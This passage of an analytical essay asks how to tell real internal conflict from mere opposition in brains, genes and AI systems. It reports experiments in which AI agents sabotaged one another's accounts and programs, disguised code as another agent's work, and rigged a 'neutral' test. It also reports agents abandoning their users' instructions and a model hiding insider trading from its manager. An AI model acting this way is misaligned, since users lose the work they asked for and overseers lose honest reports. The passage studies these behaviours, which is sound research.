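| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents for the business but worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents more often refused to write a proposal, but this accounts for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also gave teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

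This result does not establish that the members of a team had different goals and fought over the outcome, though some of the transcripts do show opposition. In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns got no reply, and the others then left them out of later emails. But all the agents were copies of one model with different roles, and the study did not test whether the objectors would have looked for another way to stop the proposal. Many objectors did not try to stop it. When one agent proposed something unethical, others often added a warning or suggested keeping compliance records, and the proposal went ahead.

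Miscommunication explains some of the other failures. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not check whether the new code conflicted with their own.

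Much of the gap looks like shared drift, in which all the members move away from the intended standard without disagreeing about it. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents that had to make financial projections or search the web did not consider whether the plan was acceptable. This resembles Demski and Garrabrant's staircase designer, except that the agents show no sign of having come to care about projections for their own sake. They left out what their instructions did not mention. The single agent in the consultancy also had to simulate a discussion among the same roles before writing its proposal, so producing the gap required dividing the work among separate copies, not just giving the model several voices.

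These explanations come from reading transcripts, and Shen and colleagues did not test them by removing one cause at a time. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, so dividing the work doesn't always lower ethics scores. The researchers found similar gaps with another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format.

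Shen and colleagues also specified a conflict by telling some members of a consultancy to ignore ethics and leaving the others' instructions unchanged. They tested 90 teams of various sizes and structures. For every team with mixed instructions, some team whose members all had the same kind of instructions scored at least as well on both business and ethics. This is better evidence than the main comparison that different goals can make a team less effective, although the experimenters assigned those goals.

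### Unplanned coordination and conflict

Anthropic studied larger groups, including many with a common goal. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and could discuss their work on a shared forum. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text used to measure a model's output. Independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the independent agents' assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents in the group specialised and built their own tools. They had no conflict to resolve, and one agent's missed flaw did not spoil another's work.

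Groups did much worse when their members depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but the groups adopted few of them because agents often abandoned changes that clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by working almost entirely on their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. All the games were poor. The edits clashed even though the agents shared the same goal, so this was a failure of coordination rather than a conflict of interest.

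Another experiment tested agents that had a common goal but different information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent had private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents either did not mention their private facts or did not insist on them once the others seemed to agree. Anthropic compares this to human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

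Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice, which can cause trouble even when they don't disagree. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for access up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. There was no penalty for making requests, so each agent made as many as it could, like the two parts of the brain that always bid 10, and together they made the system nearly useless. Their similar strategies made the competition for capacity much more damaging.

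Anthropic found the most open hostility in an experiment with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. The agents made the conflict worse by mistaking incompatible instructions for malice, but the instructions created it, since the program could end up in only one language. The experiment is therefore not evidence that agents with a common goal develop opposing ones.

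In some runs, the agents got past the two obstacles to bargaining by explaining their instructions to one another, removing their hostile code and asking a person to decide. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end. More capable models were not always gentler, and Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace.

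In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the other two gave up their versions, which meant abandoning their users' instructions.

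## How to tell true conflict from simulated or apparent conflict

The three agents that fought over a program's language met both of Spurrett's conditions for real conflict inside a system. They had incompatible preferences about what the whole system should do, and they had ways to express them, such as disabling one another's accounts. This case is easy to judge because anyone can read the agents' instructions. The parts of a brain or a neural network have no such instructions, so an observer has to infer what preferences they have, if any.

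### Are two conditions enough?

One possible addition is that each part must qualify as an agent. Spurrett's wording nearly requires this already, because a preference, unlike a mere push, should predict what the part does in new situations. Stating the requirement explicitly excludes the office heater and air conditioner. Genes are an apparent counterexample, but the requirement can stand as long as anyone who applies it says which system is supposed to be the agent. Spurrett says that maternal and paternal genes really do have some incompatible interests, yet a copy of Igf2 in a mouse would go on making growth factor even if growth had become harmful. The gene's lineage together with natural selection does adapt when the effects of growth change, just as a thermostat together with its designers does.

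The opposition must also survive shared information. This excludes the two sensors, which had the same payoff but different evidence. Information can also create conflict, so agreement between parts does not show that they have none. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* considers animals that can make themselves taste bad, which also protects their siblings. Genes that carry no mark of which parent they came from all favour the same investment in bad taste. Once they carry a mark, genes from the mother favour at least that much and genes from the father at most that much, since siblings who share a mother may have different fathers. Spurrett compares the unmarked genes to people behind a "veil of ignorance", who have to choose rules without knowing their own position. The shared information therefore has to include whatever a part needs to determine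 which outcome benefits it.

Mutual adjustment, where each part responds to the other's moves, is better treated as evidence of conflict than as part of its definition. The strictest proposal requires it, but that would exclude too much. A commenter on *towards sub agent dynamics and conflict* describes someone who wakes up with a hangover. The motive to be productive gives this person a reason to swear off drinking. The motive to have fun concerns only the present, so it produces no resistance the next morning. The two motives favour different lives, even though only one of them leads to any manoeuvring.

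True conflict, then, requires sub-agents whose preferences remain incompatible when they share information, and some means of acting on those preferences.

### Five tests

The easiest test is to trace what the training or selection process rewarded each part for. As with the hotel cleaners, this shows where any conflict would have come from, but not whether there is one.

This test can also go wrong if the tester looks only at the reward. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The prompt did not tell GPT-4 to lie, but it did supply the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. Shkolnikov uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating an objective that the context gave to a character as one that the model developed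 independently. The same mistake is possible with training data, which contain many stories of people divided against themselves.

A tester can also give both parts the same information. If they then agree, as the two sensors did, they had differed only about the facts. If they still disagree, they may have different utilities. But it may instead be that one of them can't use the new information, or needs time to learn what it means, as the habit system of a full rat does.

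Researchers who study neural networks usually weaken or strengthen one part and watch whether another compensates. Compensation alone is weak evidence that a part is pursuing a result, because a thermostat also compensates when someone opens a window. A stronger test is to block the part's usual means of compensating. A thermostat with an unplugged heater keeps switching it on, whereas a person who wants to be warm will close the window or find a blanket. The tester can also reverse the effect of those means and see whether the part reverses its behaviour. A part that passes both tests is pursuing a result rather than repeating a response.

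The effects of weakening a part are easier to misread than the effects of strengthening it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested whether a language model's answer could be replaced with another by changing the internal features linked to each. Changing random sets of features removed the original answer 74% to 88% of the time in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended replacement. Damaging almost anything can stop a behaviour, but producing a particular new one requires features that carry the relevant content.

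We can test whether a part's utility differs from the design objective by offering it a new way to gain at the whole's expense. The food adviser that could falsify the selector's reading was an imaginary example. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* models a possible real one, in which rival genes can raise the risk of harm to the organism that carries them. The gene with less to lose from that harm, or more to gain from winning, gets more influence over the organism's traits. In the model where both genes escalate at once, making escalation safer does not help, because they escalate further until the outcome is as bad as before. The paper suggests that brinkmanship between genes might help explain some cancers and why so many early mammalian embryos die. But an ordinary flaw in development could look the same.

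A part that ignores such an opportunity may share the whole's goal, or it may not have discovered the opportunity. Two parts that both take it may not be in conflict with each other. The AI sellers that coordinated their prices, for example, gained at their customers' expense by cooperating with each other.

The remaining test is to offer a compromise, ideally one that rivals would accept and partners would refuse. Suppose one part of an animal bids to approach food worth 8, and another bids to retreat from a danger that would do 6 in harm. If both bid 10 and a coin toss decides, the approach part gets food worth 4 on average and the retreat part avoids 3 of the harm. Now suppose the animal could also feed at the edge of the clearing, where it would get food worth 4.5 and avoid 3.2 of the harm.

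| | Coin toss | Approach | Feed at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach part | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Retreat part | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Animal | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

Two rivals that would otherwise toss a coin would both gain by accepting an offer to feed at the edge. Two parts that shared the animal's payoff would refuse it, because approaching is better for the animal. Parts with fixed bids would not respond to the offer. A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because real rivals also turn down good deals that they cannot enforce, and rivals with exactly opposite utilities have no deal that would benefit both.

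### What happens when researchers intervene on trained networks

Most language models pass each piece of text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total, which the next layer reads. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether layers push this total in the same direction. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not generally push in opposite directions.

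This opposition is emergent, because the models' initial training rewards only the whole network's prediction of the next piece of text. One model, OLMo 7B, showed no consistent opposition after 5% of this training but had begun to show it by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues then varied one layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction the contribution would have. Patrawala and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve rivalry, in which one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. For the digits "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the context to leave only "million".

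They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest components of a layer's contribution almost completely and amplified other strong components by about half. If its function were only to oppose the layer before it, we would not expect it to amplify anything. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) likewise describes a component that suppresses another but seems to play a supportive role by slightly adjusting what the other does.

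When a component is removed from a model, backup components can compensate by contributing more, and opposing components can compensate by suppressing less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small language model. Researchers removed ten attention heads, which are components that carry information from one piece of text to another, one at a time. As they did so, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. Both changes made up for part of the damage.

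Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether components like these react to damage at all. They had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's signal λ from 1, its normal strength, through 0, where it favoured neither answer, to −1, where it favoured the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favoured the right one. They measured how much each of the other components then contributed to the right verdict, and found that this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

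*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For example, if *own* is 0.2 and γ is −0.6, the component contributes −0.4 when the core works normally, which pushes against the right verdict. If a researcher sets the core to neutral, the contribution rises to 0.2. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though it appears to compensate for the loss of the core.

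Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. If a component were a backup that switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed level and then jumped. A component with a fixed slope is no more of an agent than a thermostat. However, the experiment covered only one-word verdicts, and other smooth curves might fit as well as straight lines.

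Ahmad and colleagues also show why deleting a component can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to 0 gives a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, because the neutral value is 2. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a more basic error in existing code meant to switch off one attention head. The code acted after the network had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a little of each.

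Even a clean intervention may not show what a component opposes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers attention heads that help a model give the true answer when its prompt contains a false one. These heads might suppress false answers, or they might suppress copying from the prompt, whatever it contains. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour when the prompt is false, but only the second predicts that the heads will also suppress a true answer that appears in the prompt. A utility function that rewards truth could therefore fit the heads' behaviour perfectly in an experiment with false prompts and fail in one with true prompts.

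*Retrieval and competition* (2026) clearly demonstrates opposition between circuits in a network that models proteins. One circuit predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein and is silent elsewhere. When researchers removed the competing circuits, it predicted methionine everywhere, which shows that the other circuits had been suppressing it. But this doesn't show that the circuit had been trying to predict methionine everywhere, any more than removing a shutter from a lamp shows that the lamp had been trying to shine.

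*When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (Gupta, Krier and Matlin, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to opposed goals. One language model had two clients with contrary aims, such as keeping cash available and investing it for years, and was asked to make a decision on behalf of one of them. The results include only cases that the model got right when it had a single client. In 22% of these, it departed from the current client's goal, and in half of those it chose what the other client wanted.

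The model stores numbers for the text it has already read. Gupta and colleagues deleted some of the numbers for the other client's goal, which roughly doubled the odds of the current client's option relative to the other client's. Deleting as many numbers from the rest of that client's text had less effect. Deleting numbers for the current client's goal instead shifted the odds the other way in all 20 scenarios. The effect on decisions was smaller, and the most effective deletion corrected 23 of the 166 decisions that had departed from the current client's goal.

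A network can contain two goal representations that push a decision in opposite directions. However, the experimenters wrote both goals into the prompt, and a stored goal is a fixed record that cannot respond when someone deletes the other. The shift in the odds resembles scales tipping when a weight is removed. To find sub-agents, researchers would have to check whether something in the model pursued the losing client's goal by another route.

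### Why reports from inside are weak evidence

The feeling of being torn is unreliable evidence of inner conflict, though people often take it as proof. Spurrett argues that there is no reason to suppose that introspection can detect all such conflict, and ample reason to distrust what it reveals about the parts of a mind. A language model's reports of inner conflict have further problems.

A model may report a choice it had not made before it was asked, as when it names the object it was supposedly thinking of in twenty questions. Shkolnikov adds that when a model explains a choice, it may have produced the rationale only after choosing. Similarly, a model that writes "part of me wanted to object earlier" may be forming the objection for the first time as it writes.

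Sometimes a model's behaviour does reveal opposition. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of a report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that kept writing "81.0 mW" after working out that the answer was 405 or 810 mW, and complained that it kept writing the wrong number. This happens in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, and is about 70% rarer in Mythos Preview than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven*, Opus 4.6 describes such cases as a memorised wrong answer overriding a computed one. It says it does not know whether a model's remark that a demon has possessed it is a language pattern or a reason to worry about the model's welfare.

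The repeated wrong number is good evidence that two processes favour different answers. The complaint adds little, because the model learned from human writing and a person in that position would write something similar. Neither shows that the losing process wanted anything. If the error disappears when the model is asked to answer in watts or in words, the faulty process was probably producing a familiar string of characters. If the answer still amounts to eighty-one milliwatts in every format, the process is at least promoting an answer rather than a string.

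Training can also directly shape a model's reports about itself. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview for its opinion of the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The model wrote that it had noticed "something like an internal pull toward hedging and refusal". When asked whether it endorsed the document, it said yes in all 25 samples, each time adding that a model trained on a document is in a poor position to judge it. The remark about hedging has the same problem, because the training that produced any such pull may also have taught the model to describe one.

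Written reasoning may match the computation behind an answer, but readers cannot tell from the text alone. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) therefore compares the two as separate processes, whose content develops more similarly when the written reasoning is faithful. A model's choices are better evidence than its descriptions, but they also depend on how the question is asked. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites research in which models' priorities shifted when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A utility function that fits a model's choices in only one question format is therefore a poor candidate for the utility function of a sub-agent.

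### Six cases compared

The table applies the tests to cases from earlier sections. The entries for the bidding parts follow from the assumptions of that example.

| Case | What training or selection rewards | Opposed with the same information? | Adjusts to the other side? | Would gain at the whole's expense? | Would accept a compromise? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold receptors | The animal's fitness | No | No, each responds to temperature | No | Nothing to settle | Opposition only |
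| Adversarial networks during training | Contrary scores on the fakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little to offer | True and specified |
| Imprinted genes | Success of different relatives | Yes | Yes, over generations | Yes, in models | Hard to enforce | True and specified, between lineages |
| A reasoning model's inner dialogue | Correct answers from the whole trace | Only in the wording | No sign of it | Untested | Untested | Simulated, on present evidence |
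| Food and danger parts, fixed bids | Separate rewards, by assumption | Yes, by assumption | No | No means | No means | Latent conflict |
| Food and danger parts, learned bids | Separate rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | True and specified |

The adversarial generator can gain by repeatedly producing one face that fools the discriminator, even though the developer wants variety. This conflict is real only during training, because afterwards the weights no longer change and neither network can respond to the other.

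The imprinted genes Igf2 and Igf2r could both produce less and leave the mouse the same size while using fewer resources. But a mutation usually affects one gene at a time, and whichever gene's output fell first would lose influence over growth.

The best evidence about the inner dialogue comes from the steering experiment by Kim and colleagues. When they lowered the activity of the feature for surprise, the model reasoned in flat statements without debate. A sub-agent might have found another way to argue, but none of the voices did. This is only mild evidence against sub-agents, since the intervention may have left them no other way to argue.

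The parts with fixed bids are the hardest to classify. They count as a latent conflict only because the example assigns them separate utilities. An experimenter who found such a circuit in a real animal would see two signals and a comparison, with no reason to call it more than opposition. If the parts later became able to learn, the experimenter could soon tell from their bids whether they were in conflict or merely opposed.

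### A fact about mechanism or a useful description?

Two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about what it means to say that a system has internal conflict. Realists hold that the conflict is a fact about the system's mechanism, while instrumentalists hold that it is a way of describing the system, and that the description is good if it predicts well.

The realist's best argument is that systems with the same behaviour can differ inside, and that the difference eventually affects what they do. One animal may choose by adding up considerations and another through two circuits with opposed targets, yet they may make identical choices for years. If one of those circuits is then damaged or gains a new power, the two animals will behave differently. A utility function fitted only to their past choices would not predict this.

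*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* examines how a person could resist what they most strongly desire at that moment. Some philosophers say a helpful thought occurs to the person, who might picture a cookie as a lump of fat. Others say the person gives themselves an order, or that a deliberative system blocks the desire while it remains the strongest. The paper argues that everyday psychology allows too many explanations to settle the question, so theories must also fit what scientists know about the brain. It defends a model with several systems in which the strongest desire always wins. If that model is correct, nobody can resist their strongest desire, though they can still control other very strong ones.

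Instrumentalists can reply that a complete account of the mechanism would still leave a choice of words. If a circuit compares two signals and passes on the larger, one person may call this a contest between two systems and another may call it one system weighing two considerations. No further measurement would show that either is wrong. The instrumentalist's approach has also succeeded in biology. As the *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* explains, Haig treats an organism as a kind of society whose genes may not "agree" on what it should do. Some critics find this too centred on genes, but the reviewer considers it powerful and almost unavoidable. The theory can predict which parent's copy of the gene Igf2 will promote growth without assuming that the gene has desires.

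The two positions are closer than they seem if instrumentalists also want to predict what happens when someone interferes with the parts, because they must then reject any description that fits only past behaviour, for the same reasons as the realist. The hardest case left is the food adviser, which might care only about food or might share the animal's goal but always take the water level to be 100. Suppose an experimenter found a stored 100 inside the adviser and changed it to 2 on a day when the animal had plenty of food. If the adviser then recommended the stream, both sides could agree that it had shared the animal's goal all along but had been wrong about the water. If there were no such number, a realist could say the adviser's goal is food, and an instrumentalist could say the two descriptions differ only in wording.
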